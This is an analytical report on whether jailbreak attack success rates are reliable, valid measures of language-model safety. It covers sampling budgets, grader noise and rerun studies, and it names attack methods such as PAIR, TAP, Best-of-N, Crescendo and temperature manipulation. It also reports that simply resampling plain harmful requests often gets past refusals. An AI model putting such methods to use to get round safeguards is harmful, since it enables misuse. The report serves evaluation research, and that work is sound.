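# Do jailbreak and red-team success rates measure a stable property of a language model?

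## What an attack success rate counts and what a stable property would be

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and produces new text in reply to a prompt. Developers train publicly available models to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon or running a fraud, and many developers add filters outside the model that block such exchanges. A jailbreak is an attempt to get past these safeguards through the prompt. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes it as an attack by the system's own user, unlike attacks that hide instructions in a web page or document for the system to read later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as getting the system to "produce harmful content".

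NIST defines red teaming as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. A red team may look for jailbreaks, but also for leaks of private data or failures that nobody had anticipated. Red teaming traditionally produces a set of examples. One working attack proves that a vulnerability exists, and an engineer can start fixing it without knowing the attack's success rate.

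Testers increasingly summarize red-teaming results as an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers use these rates to claim that one system is more vulnerable than another, that a safeguard helped, or that a new attack beats an old one. Such claims treat the rate as a stable property of the model or the attack, which another team would also find if it ran the test next month. Whether the rate is such a property depends first on what it counts.

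### From a request to a percentage

A tester first chooses a set of harmful requests, written in plain words before any attack rewords them. Most academic testers take these from public collections. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that the usual collections hold 100 to 500 requests, and that researchers often cut these down, sometimes to 40 or 50, to save computing time. Testers then use this small set to represent every harmful request someone might make of the model.

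The tester then applies an attack, which can reword each request, wrap it in other text, or leave the wording alone and change the settings under which the model runs. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of attack in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, including translation into languages that are rare in training data, fictional framing, persuasion, and automated searches that revise the prompt based on earlier replies. An attack may produce one prompt per request or dozens. Many testers also send the requests without an attack as a baseline.

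The tester then sends the prompts to the model and collects the responses, which can vary by chance. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every candidate. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. It never does so at zero, which researchers call greedy decoding, and does so more often as the setting rises. The random seed is the number that starts the sequence of random draws, so the same seed with the same software, hardware and settings should reproduce the same text. If the temperature is above zero and the seed isn't fixed, the model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next.

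A grader, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or a second language model, marks each response as a success or a failure, with some errors of its own. Last, the tester combines the marks. Suppose the test has n requests and allows the attacker up to K responses for each one; K is the attempt budget. Let sᵢ equal 1 if the grader passes at least one response to request i, and 0 if it passes none. The attack success rate is then

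ASR(K) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Nguyen and colleagues give an equivalent formula and note that it gives "a fraction of goals, not of individual responses"; their "goals" are what this report calls requests. The two fractions can be very different. Suppose each of 50 requests is tried 100 times, producing 5,000 responses. If 25 requests succeed exactly once each, the grader has passed 25 responses, or 0.5%, but the attack success rate is 50%. The rate would still be 50% if those 25 requests had succeeded on all 100 attempts.

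The name "attack success rate" misleads, as Chouldechova and colleagues complain, because it suggests a share of attacks. Their own introduction defines the rate that way, and a later section corrects it. They also show that testers combine the marks in several ways and report the result under the same name. A one-shot rate sets K to 1. Another common version counts a request as a success for the attacker if any one of many prompts or settings works on it. Some testers instead try each prompt template on the whole set of requests and report the highest average any template achieves. This figure is usually lower because it counts only that one template's successes.

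### What repeated attempts do to the number

The effect of the budget follows from a short piece of probability. Let p be the per-request success probability, the chance that one attempt on one particular request succeeds. The chance that the attempt fails is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and p stays fixed, the chance that all K of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself K times, or (1 − p)^K. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so

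P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

For p = 0.01, a single attempt has a 1% chance of success. With 90 attempts, the example Nguyen and colleagues use, 0.99^90 is about 0.40, so the chance of at least one success is about 60%. With 392 attempts, it is about 98%. The figure of 392 comes from an attack published in 2023 that, according to Chouldechova and colleagues, ran every request under 49 generation settings and drew eight responses from each. The table adds a request ten times harder and one ten times easier.

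| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 90 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The model stays the same across the columns, but the number of attempts changes how well the test separates one request from another. A single attempt hardly distinguishes the first two rows. After 392 attempts, those rows are 66 points apart, while the lower two have converged near 100%.

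Nguyen and colleagues saw the effect in Llama 2-7B, an older open model, when they sent it 50 harmful requests with no attack. None succeeded when they sampled one response per request. When they sampled 100 per request, at the default temperature of a popular tool for running such models, a language-model grader that checks for specific and convincing answers gave a success rate of 50%, and one researcher's informal reading gave about 42%. Grading errors can cause part of such a rise, because each extra response is another chance for a false positive. The manual reading suggests that they did not cause most of this rise, although it rests on one person's judgement.

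An adaptive attack breaks both of the formula's assumptions, because each new prompt builds on the last reply. Requests also differ in difficulty, so a rate for a whole test averages many different curves. As a result, the ranking of two models can change with the number of attempts, even if neither model changes and the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of complying on any attempt at any request, while model B always complies with 5% of the requests and never with the rest. With one attempt per request, the expected rates are 1% for A and 5% for B, so A looks safer. From the sixth attempt on, A has the higher rate, and at 392 attempts it reaches 98% while B is still at 5%.

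Real models show the same kind of spread between requests. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests, under each of 49 settings, from two versions of Llama 2. The average chance of success on a single response stayed near 20% across almost all the settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, while others went from practically no chance to a small one, which over 49 attempts adds up to a much larger chance of at least one success.

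None of this by itself makes the rate unstable. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at the coast, but its boiling point is stable at a given pressure. A tester can likewise state K and compare rates only where the conditions match, a requirement that Chouldechova and colleagues develop into a formal framework. The harder cases are those in which the rate changes even though every stated condition stayed the same, or changes with a condition that nobody thought to state.

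### Reliability and validity

Psychologists and other social scientists have long measured things they cannot see, and they distinguish between a measurement's test-retest reliability and its construct validity. Test-retest reliability is the degree to which repeating the measurement under the same conditions gives the same result. For a language model, according to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), that means giving the same prompt to the same version of the model, under the same settings, on another occasion. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure, such as safety or robustness. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which a tape measure captures directly.

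A bathroom scale can be reliable without being a valid measure of fitness. If a man steps on it three times in one morning and it reads 82 kilograms each time, its test-retest reliability is excellent. But as a measure of his fitness, the reading has very little construct validity, because a rower and a man who never exercises can weigh the same, and a more precise scale would not change that.

Jailbreak tests can also give consistent results without measuring what they are meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who defines harmful behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Every grader would agree, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety. Greedy decoding is a more realistic example. It removes the random draws, so a rerun on the same system should return the same responses and the same rate. Beyer and colleagues report that it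 is the dominant setup in jailbreak research but does not match practical chatbots, which sample their responses. A model that refuses under greedy decoding may still give harmful answers a significant fraction of the time under ordinary sampling.

A measurement that varies widely at random cannot track anything closely. *From Prompts to Constructs* quantifies this limit. If a test has a reliability of 0.40, on a scale where 1 is perfect, its observed correlation with even a perfectly measured outcome cannot exceed the square root of 0.40, about 0.63. Good personality questionnaires reach reliabilities of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks, but many current measurements on language models fall well below that under realistic conditions.

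Test designers often leave both questions open. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, most of them about abilities other than resisting attack. Of these, 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Benchmarks of alignment, meaning whether models behave as intended, often targeted a contested idea such as "harmlessness", and people who disagree about what that word covers will also disagree about whether a test has measured it.

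### Three meanings of "stable property"

Calling an attack success rate a stable property of a model could mean any of three things, which correspond roughly to test-retest reliability, agreement with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity), and prediction of related outcomes (predictive validity). These three concepts are parts of a scheme by Jacobs and Wallach that *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises.

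In the least demanding sense, an attack success rate is stable if a rerun gives the same number within some margin. Beyer and colleagues calculate that when 75 of 150 requests succeed, the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, without accounting for randomness in the responses. That interval applies to new requests of the same kind. A tester who reuses the original 150 removes the variation that comes from the choice of requests and should expect closer agreement, but learns only about those 150.

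A second possibility is that the success rates change from test to test but the ranking of the models does not. A stricter grader might halve every rate and a larger budget might double it, while model A stays harder to break than model B. A stable ranking would be enough for a customer choosing between two products, but it would have to hold across reasonable tests, and people can disagree about which tests are reasonable. The hibiscus test is not reasonable, but a test with one attempt per request and a test with 392 may both be, since some attackers give up at once and others run a script overnight. The imaginary models A and B rank in opposite orders on those two tests.

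The most ambitious claim is that the rate reveals a disposition, a lasting tendency that also holds outside the test. Glass, for example, is fragile even when nothing is striking it. A model disposed to resist misuse would also resist attacks that testers hadn't tried, from people they hadn't considered. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains that such a prediction about a model's abilities could be supported if several tests of the same ability agree with one another more than with tests of other things. Anyone who cites a low rate as a reason to release a model needs similar evidence, along with estimates of how many users will attack the model and how much damage a successful answer would do. An attack success rate includes neither estimate, and risk, as Bengio and colleagues define it, combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

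Evidence for stability in one of these senses may not be evidence for the others. A test with greedy decoding may return 12% on every run and predict nothing about the released product. A noisy test may give one model 15% one week and 25% the next, and another model 80% and then 90%, but still rank the two correctly each time. Each finding about attack success rates therefore has to be checked against all three meanings separately.

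## Measurement theory on when two rates can be compared

In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft asked when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. They found that published comparisons often aren't meaningful, because the two rates estimate different things or because one of them is a poor measurement. Their method comes from measurement theory, which social scientists apply to concepts such as democracy.

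They start with a clinical trial in which 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of those on the usual one. These figures are facts about the people in the trial. A doctor who says the new treatment will save more patients is making a claim about people outside the trial, and a doctor who calls it the better treatment has also decided that three-year survival outweighs side effects and cost. The survival rate on the new treatment in the wider population is the estimand, the quantity the doctor wants to know, and the trial's 65% is an estimate of it.

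Suppose the trial had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the figures would still estimate different things. Chouldechova and colleagues think that jailbreak studies commonly make comparisons like this, though no reasonable medical study would.

### From a concept to a number

Their framework has four levels. The top level is a broad concept, such as safety, with all the conflicting meanings that people give it. The tester turns the concept into a precise definition, turns the definition into a test, and runs the test to get a number.

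Suppose a bank wants to know whether its chatbot is safe. It might define a failure as a response that helps a customer defraud someone, and decide to focus on the frauds its customers actually attempt and on people who give up after ten tries. Its staff then write 100 requests, a script that sends each one ten times, and instructions for a language model that grades the responses. They run the script and get an attack success rate of 23%.

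The number can mislead for two reasons. The definition may have little to do with safety, as in the "hibiscus" example, a problem Chouldechova and colleagues call a conceptual gap. Or the definition may be sound but the 100 requests or the grader may represent it badly, which is measurement error. A tester who writes the script without first defining "safety" cannot tell the two problems apart, and Chouldechova and colleagues think testers usually skip that step.

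For jailbreaks, the precise definition takes the form of a threat model with three parts:

- The success criterion, s, equals 1 if a response to a request really is the undesirable behaviour and 0 if it isn't. Testers can rarely observe s directly. It might be the verdict that experts would reach if they applied the company's policy to every response.
- The request distribution, D, describes which requests matter and how often each one comes up.
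- The conditions, C, cover the attacker's resources, information and access, such as whether the attacker can develop the attack on the target model or has to develop it on another model and hope that it transfers.

With an attempt budget of K, the estimand is then

α(K) = the probability that s = 1 for at least one of K responses, for a request drawn from D under conditions C

The measured rate, ASR(K), estimates α(K), using the grader in place of s and the tester's list of requests in place of D.

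Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements that together are enough to make a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that comparing the two estimands, the quantities the rates are meant to estimate, would support the claim if both were known exactly. Measurement validity requires that each rate be a sound estimate of its own estimand. Validity can fail if the grader makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's, or if some of the supposedly harmful requests are harmless.

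Running the same test on two models does not guarantee that their rates can be compared. If a developer trains a new version of a model on a public test set, the test no longer measures the same thing in the new version as in the old one. Rates can also be comparable when the tests differ. To compare how often a chatbot produces toxic speech in English and in French, a tester in Canada needs one definition of toxic speech but different prompts and graders for each language. This is a problem for shared jailbreak benchmarks, which try to make rates comparable by fixing the procedure.

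Researchers often skip the definition. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the grading model. Without a stated s, nobody can say how often the grader is wrong.

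The request distribution is often just as vague. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 17.1% chose any of their items by random sampling from a defined set. They give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on that exam would not predict how the model does with larger numbers.

Comparisons between kinds of harm are also undermined when the distribution of requests is undefined. A model that complies with 60% of requests about adult content and 20% of those about crime may be more vulnerable on the first topic, or the test's requests about adult content may have been easier. Chouldechova and colleagues would accept the comparison if both sets of requests reflected what users actually ask, because the two rates would then describe how the model behaves in use.

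### Several estimands under one name

Even with s and D fixed, the same name covers several estimands. The table adapts a longer list by Chouldechova and colleagues.

| What counts as a success | What the rate estimates |
|---|---|
| The only response to a request passes | The chance that a single attempt works |
| Any of K responses to the same prompt passes | The chance that a persistent user succeeds at least once |
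| Any of several attack prompts, or any of several model settings, works on the request | The chance that an attacker who tries every variant succeeds at least once |
| One prompt template, the best of many, works on new requests | How well the best all-purpose template works |
| One prompt template, the best of many, works on the requests used to build it | How well that template works on requests it was tuned to |

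All the rates but the first generally rise as the tester adds responses, prompts or templates to choose from. Under the definition in *The Great Pretender* (2026), the rate can instead fall sharply as the number of repeats grows, because prompts that worked once by chance no longer count. Labels are inconsistent across papers. Two well-known papers both report a "Top-1" rate, but one uses the definition in the third row and the other uses the one in the last. Chouldechova and colleagues often could not tell which version a paper had used, even from its published code. A rate usually can't be recomputed afterwards unless the testers saved very detailed records.

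### The 89% and the 31%

Their main case is a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues compared their own attack with an older one. Their attack changes only the model's text-generation settings, not the request. The older attack uses an automated search to find a string of characters to add to the request. On the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack and 31% for the search, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

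The 31% came from a search that ran for 500 steps on each request. The testers then drew one response to the final prompt, so this is a one-attempt rate. The 89% came from the settings attack described in the previous section, which drew 392 responses to each request. A scoring model picked the most promising response and the testers graded that one, so the 89% is close to a best-of-392 rate.

The authors suggest a fairer test, which would draw responses to 392 of the 500 prompts that the search produces along the way and count any success. They did not run it, so the older attack may still be weaker, but the 58-point gap is not evidence either way.

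They reran the Llama 2 settings attack from the previous section to separate the effect of changing the setting from that of trying many times. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, above the original maximum of 1.0. On the 13-billion-parameter model, one-attempt success stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while best-of-49 success climbed. An attacker who changed the setting and asked once would have gained almost nothing, which partly contradicts the 2023 paper's claim that some settings make models more vulnerable. On the 7-billion-parameter model, one-attempt success also rose noticeably with temperature, so the result is less clear.

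In 2024, Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks on eight models, giving the attacks about 50 tries per request. As a baseline, they also sent the plain requests without an attack, but only once each. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this baseline scored 0.31. In their last experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 tries too, at temperature 2.0, and the rate was 0.83. That was higher than most of the 17 attacks, which had scored below 0.6 on that model, and close to the best, which had scored 0.88.

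A stricter grader would probably have lowered the 0.83. Unlike Chu's group, Chouldechova and colleagues used the classifier from the 2023 paper, which seems to be generous. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated plain requests to the same model, as the previous section described, that classifier gave 80% where their stricter grader gave 50%. Even so, the rise from repetition alone is large enough to support the advice of Chouldechova and colleagues that a new attack given many tries should have to beat plain repetition with the same number of tries.

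Matching the budgets can also change which attack has the higher success rate. On Vicuna, another older open model, Nguyen and colleagues first found a 64% success rate for an attack that rewrites the request and 32% for one that wraps it in a fictional scene. When they limited both to five responses per request, the rewriting attack's rate fell to 16% and the fictional-scene attack's rate rose to 66%. They had also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the budget alone may not explain the reversal.

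*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, using the same requests and the same grader. The attack that makes random changes to the text had a lower success rate than the other after one attempt, but a higher one after 15.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that the diagnosis by Chouldechova and colleagues doesn't quantify the gap in the evidence. This is partly fair. The reruns do put numbers on particular comparisons, but they don't show what share of published comparisons would fail, and Chouldechova and colleagues chose well-known papers that illustrate the problem.

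### How the average can stay flat while the best-of-49 rate climbs

A setting can leave the average chance of success on one attempt unchanged and still greatly raise the chance of success over 49 attempts, because different distributions of per-request success probabilities can have the same average.

Suppose a model sampled at a low temperature always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80. Its one-attempt and best-of-49 rates are both 20%, because repetition doesn't help with a request that never succeeds.

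Raising the temperature makes responses vary more. Suppose it lowers the chance of success per attempt from 100% to 92% for the 20 easy requests and raises it from zero to 2% for the 80 hard ones. The average is still 20%, since (20 × 0.92 + 80 × 0.02) / 100 = 0.20. But a request with a 2% chance per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts (1 − 0.98^49 ≈ 0.63). About 50 of the 80 hard requests now succeed at least once, along with practically all of the easy ones, so the best-of-49 rate is about 70%.

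For a given average success rate per attempt, the best-of-K rate is lowest when each request either always or never succeeds, and highest when all requests have the same chance of success. Llama 2's per-request probabilities moved closer to equal as the temperature rose.

The hardest requests also determine how the rate grows at large budgets. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined data from repeated attacks with 159 harmful requests on several leading models of the time. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all K attempts fail is (1 − p)^K, which shrinks exponentially as K grows. Across the whole set, the rate typically approached 100% much more slowly, because a small group of requests with tiny success probabilities kept failing long after the others had succeeded. Llama 3 8B was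 an exception, and its rate rose faster because every request succeeded within the budget, leaving no such group.

Feng and colleagues turned this into a forecasting method. They assume that the per-request probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β (this α is not the estimand above). When the number of attempts, N, is large, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). If α is 0.4, for example, making ten times as many attempts leaves about 40% of those requests still without a success. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

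The forecast assumes that the model, attack, grader and requests stay the same. Feng and colleagues say that the fitted values describe the chosen requests under that procedure and are "not universal constants".

### Whether the rate belongs to the model

If the rate depends on so much besides the model, the model may have no such property. *Red Teaming*, the 2024 workshop predecessor of the Microsoft paper, came close to this view when it concluded that attack success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later paper is milder and gives conditions under which they can be compared.

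Another possibility is that the model has a disposition, which shows itself only under certain conditions, as the fragility of glass does. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that a model's capabilities and propensities are dispositions. A capability concerns how performance changes as a task gets harder, and a propensity concerns how behaviour changes with the incentives in the situation. They write both as

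p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behaviour, π the conditions and θ the features of the system itself. To measure a disposition, a tester holds the system fixed, varies the conditions one believes to matter, and records how the probability of the behaviour changes. The result is a curve, or a surface if several conditions vary. A single attack success rate is at best one point on it.

One of their examples is solubility, which, like the boiling point of water, is a stable property once someone states the conditions. For solubility, those conditions are the solvent and the temperature.

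The concept still holds even if the ranking changes. At 20°C, slightly more table salt than potassium nitrate dissolves in water, but at 60°C roughly three times as much potassium nitrate as salt dissolves. Which is more soluble therefore depends on the temperature. Similarly, when two models' curves cross as the attempt budget grows, neither model ranks higher at every budget, but each still has its own curve.

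The comparison with solubility works best for the attempt budget, which is a number that testers can vary as they like. Feng and colleagues could predict results well beyond the budgets they had measured. The comparison works less well for the attacks. Chemists know which conditions affect solubility and can place most of them on a scale, but Voudouris and colleagues concede that AI has no such theory yet, and that nobody knows which features of a prompt bring out the behaviour most strongly. Without a known scale for attacks, a curve fitted to earlier attacks can't be extended to a new one. Attackers also search for the conditions under which the model fails, and measuring solubility involves no such adversary.

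For this reason, Voudouris and colleagues don't think red teaming measures a propensity. Red teamers test a small set of conditions that they happened to think of and chose to make the model fail. The paper compares scoring a model on an arbitrary set of test items to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea by dipping eight objects in it, among them a piece of chocolate and a hand, and reporting 62.5% because five of them react. Hotter tea would usually produce a higher figure, but the figure also depends on which objects are dipped.

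Some researchers have begun to report results for more than one variant of an attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting many. In both attack families it discusses, other variants succeeded on requests that the best single variant had missed. Reporting many variants gives a defender a better picture of the attacks already tried, but a list of variants is still not a measurement scale.

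*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) goes further towards what Voudouris and colleagues want by estimating propensities as underlying quantities. Adding these estimates to capability measures improved predictions of how models perform. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes a general set of propensities so that researchers don't have to invent new ones for each problem. Better predictions of task performance are encouraging, but resistance to someone actively looking for a weakness is harder to predict.

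A disposition also has to be attributed to a particular object. Voudouris and colleagues point out that a fragile glass remains fragile inside a protective box, though the glass and box together may survive a fall. The same applies to a language model behind a filter. If a company adds a filter and the success rate falls from 40% to 5%, the new rate describes the model and filter together, not the model that someone could use without the filter.

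A setting such as temperature is part of the product under test when a company fixes it for its chatbot, but it is one of the attacker's conditions when people run an open model on their own computers and choose the setting themselves. The best-of-50 rate of 0.83 at temperature 2.0 may therefore matter for a downloadable model but mean little for a chatbot that never runs at that temperature.

The evidence in this section fits the view that success rates measure a property specific to the test conditions better than the view that they measure no property at all. Llama 2's rates varied widely, but much of the variation came from the number of attempts and from differences in success rate between requests. We can therefore be fairly confident in claims about a particular model, attack, grader and budget, but not yet in claims about the model's general resistance to attack, which would require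 a theory of which conditions matter.

### Red teaming that only looks for failures

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt a large part of red teaming from their argument. A red team that only wants a working attack to show that a failure can happen, or wants to discover new kinds of failure, doesn't need a request distribution or a second rate for comparison. Someone still has to check that the response was a failure. For instance, if a chatbot appears to reveal a customer's address, the model may have made the address up.

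## Experiments that run the same attack again

The most direct way to check stability is to repeat a test with the same model, requests and attack, so that only chance can change the result. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that chance can affect the prompts an attack generates, the model's responses and an automated grader's verdicts. How much this changes the overall success rate depends on how the successes are spread across the requests.

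Suppose two other imaginary models, A and B, are tested on 100 harmful requests. A has a 10% chance of complying with any request on each attempt. B always complies with ten of the requests and never with the other 90. Both have an expected attack success rate of 10% on one attempt. If the tester repeats the attack, A will probably comply with more of the requests at least once, while B will still comply with only the same ten.

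| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rate with one attempt per request | 10% | 10% |
| Typical scatter between reruns | 3 points | none |
| Requests that succeed at least once in ten attempts | 65% | 10% |
| Requests that succeed on all ten attempts | practically none | 10% |

About two thirds of A's reruns would fall between 7% and 13%, while B would score exactly 10% every time. A tester can't tell the two apart from a single run, but could after a second run if they kept the result for each request and not just the total. A's two lists of successes would have only about one request in common, while B's would be identical.

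The scatter follows from the per-request success probabilities. If request i succeeds with probability pᵢ and the tester tries each of n requests once, the standard deviation of the rate between reruns is

√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)) / n

For A, each term under the root is 0.09, so the sum is 9 and the result is 3/100, or 3 points. For B, every term is zero, so the result is zero. The usual error bar for a percentage, √(r(1 − r)/n) for a rate r, gives 3 points for both models. That is correct for A's reruns, but for B it describes only the variation to expect with new requests. If the attempts are independent, the expected spread across reruns is never larger than the usual error bar, and it is often much smaller.

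### How far real reruns move

Real models fall between A and B. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents (models that write and run software on their own), ran the same attacks four times on each case. A case is one task in one of the programs through which the agent works. The table shows how many cases had attacks that compromised the agent on none, some or all of the four runs.

| Model | Cases | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
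|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 824 | 333 | 45 | 27 | 60 | 359 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 964 | 253 | 100 | 84 | 102 | 425 |

GPT-5.6-Sol is much closer to B. Attacks on it succeeded in 52.0% of cases on a single run and in 59.6% at least once in four runs. If every case had the same 52% chance, the second figure would be about 95%. Qwen3.7-Max had more cases with mixed outcomes, so its rate rose further, from 59.0% on a single run to 73.8% for at least one success in four. If the cases vary independently, these counts imply that a complete rerun would typically change either model's rate by less than one percentage point.

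The rates for two and three runs come from the same four runs. If k of M stored runs succeeded, the chance that N of them, picked at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a case with one success in four, two randomly chosen runs include that success half the time. Averaging over all the cases gives GPT-5.6-Sol a two-run rate of 56.3%. The method saves the tester from buying new responses for every attempt budget.

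The analysis kept only cases in which the agent also succeeded, all four times, at a matching task that tested its ability. This probably excluded many of the cases that an agent handles erratically, so these agents may look steadier than they are.

*SkillSafetyBench* (2026), another test of agents, repeated 60 cases three times in a smaller check and also reports a relatively stable overall success rate. Of its 30 risk categories, 16 had the same number of successes each time, and 27 varied by at most one. But the categories averaged only two cases each, so a difference of one is about half a category. The overall rate is therefore much better supported than any claim about a particular kind of harm.

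*SafeStart* (2026) reran about 470 requests on an unchanged model, with the prompts in a different order. The success rate for plain requests was 1.27% both times, although one request changed from failure to success and another from success to failure. With an attack that discourages refusals, the rate rose from 9.96% to 10.38%, as five requests changed to successes and three to failures. The overall rates understate how many results changed because most of the changes cancelled out.

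### Ten checks by a noisy grader

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chip company Qualcomm, are much more pessimistic. They write in *The Great Pretender* that the attack success rate "is not a stable quantity" and that published rates are systematically inflated. Their experiments support part of this but mostly concern the grader.

Monteuuis and colleagues ran four automated attacks with five seeds each. Best-of-N makes random changes to the text of a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the prompt after seeing each reply, and TAP does the same in a branching search. Crescendo works towards the request over several turns. They attacked five open models from Meta, Google and IBM, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The graders were two sizes of Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

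In the standard procedure, the search stops at the first prompt whose response the grader calls harmful, and that prompt counts as a success. Monteuuis and colleagues then asked for up to ten more verdicts and counted the prompt only if all of them were "harmful". An ordinary attempt budget uses the opposite rule, because one success is enough. If a successful prompt has probability p of passing each check, it passes k independent checks with probability p^k, which falls as k grows unless p is 1. As k increases, the success rate therefore approaches the share of prompts that never fail a check.

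Requiring ten harmful verdicts rather than one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and grader. PAIR's rate fell from 96% to 80%. The largest drop was for Best-of-N against the 70-billion-parameter Llama, with the larger grader.

The loss of up to a quarter of the successes appears to reflect inconsistent grading. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the grader's temperature to zero, the rate after ten checks equalled the rate after one. The target model's temperature was still 0.5, so fresh responses would have varied. The ten checks therefore appear to have regraded a single stored response, which a deterministic grader would classify the same way each time. The experiment measures how consistently Llama Guard classifies a given response, and provides little evidence about whether the model would comply with the same prompt again.

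Requiring ten identical verdicts also magnifies small inconsistencies. A grader that correctly flags a harmful response 98% of the time will flag it ten times in a row only 82% of the time (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82). The stricter rule removes false alarms, but it also counts an attack as a failure if the grader misses a harmful response even once in ten checks. So the lower figure isn't simply a corrected version of the higher one, although the paper treats it that way.

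The introduction and the results contradict each other on the effect of a higher grader temperature. According to the introduction, raising the temperature from zero to 1.0 inflates the success rate by up to 54 points. In the results the rate falls, and the largest change is Crescendo's drop from 86% to 32% under ten checks. The formula also predicts a fall. If the responses were alike, a 91% chance of passing each check would be enough to produce that drop.

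The evidence that the search itself inflates success rates is better. An attack that tries thousands of prompts and stops at the first "harmful" verdict will sometimes stop because of a grading error. When Monteuuis and colleagues made the search continue until a prompt had passed ten checks, the success rate measured with ten later checks rose by 12 to 30 points. For most combinations, further checks then made little difference. Prompts from the stricter search were less likely to have passed by luck.

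All of these figures rest on very few prompts. The results section refers to a 10-prompt evaluation set, while an appendix calculates confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts. Nearly every rate and difference in the results is an even number of percentage points, as expected from 50 trials (ten prompts with five seeds each), where each trial counts for two points. With 50 trials, a rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. With the 5,000 trials assumed in the appendix, the interval would be about one point either way.

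The small set also makes the differences between seeds hard to interpret. For most combinations, the success rate varied by at most 20 points between seeds, or two requests out of ten. For Best-of-N with the larger grader, it varied by up to 50 points. Changing the target model's temperature moved the rates by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction.

PAIR stayed ahead of TAP, and TAP ahead of Best-of-N, however many checks the testers required. The order of the combinations also held across seeds and target temperatures. This is evidence that rankings can be stable when success rates are not, though ten requests are too few to rank attacks with similar rates. The models also had fairly weak safety training, and Monteuuis and colleagues leave open whether commercial products would behave the same way.

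### Refusals that flip between runs

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that repeated the models' responses as well as the grading. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests, without an attack, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. A language model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label.

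A tester who reruns a benchmark should expect fewer changes than Larsen's headline figure, because it combines runs at different temperatures and most testers keep the temperature fixed. When only the seed varied, an average of 7.8% of requests changed label at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Using three labels also allows more changes than a pass-or-fail grade would. Counting partial compliance as refusal reduced the overall average from 24.9% to 11.4%, and counting it as compliance reduced it to 17.8%.

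The share of requests that flip rises with the number of responses, just as the success rate rises with the number of attempts. Someone who collects only one response per request will find it more useful to know how often that response's label matches the most common one. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of five responses 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, but only 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

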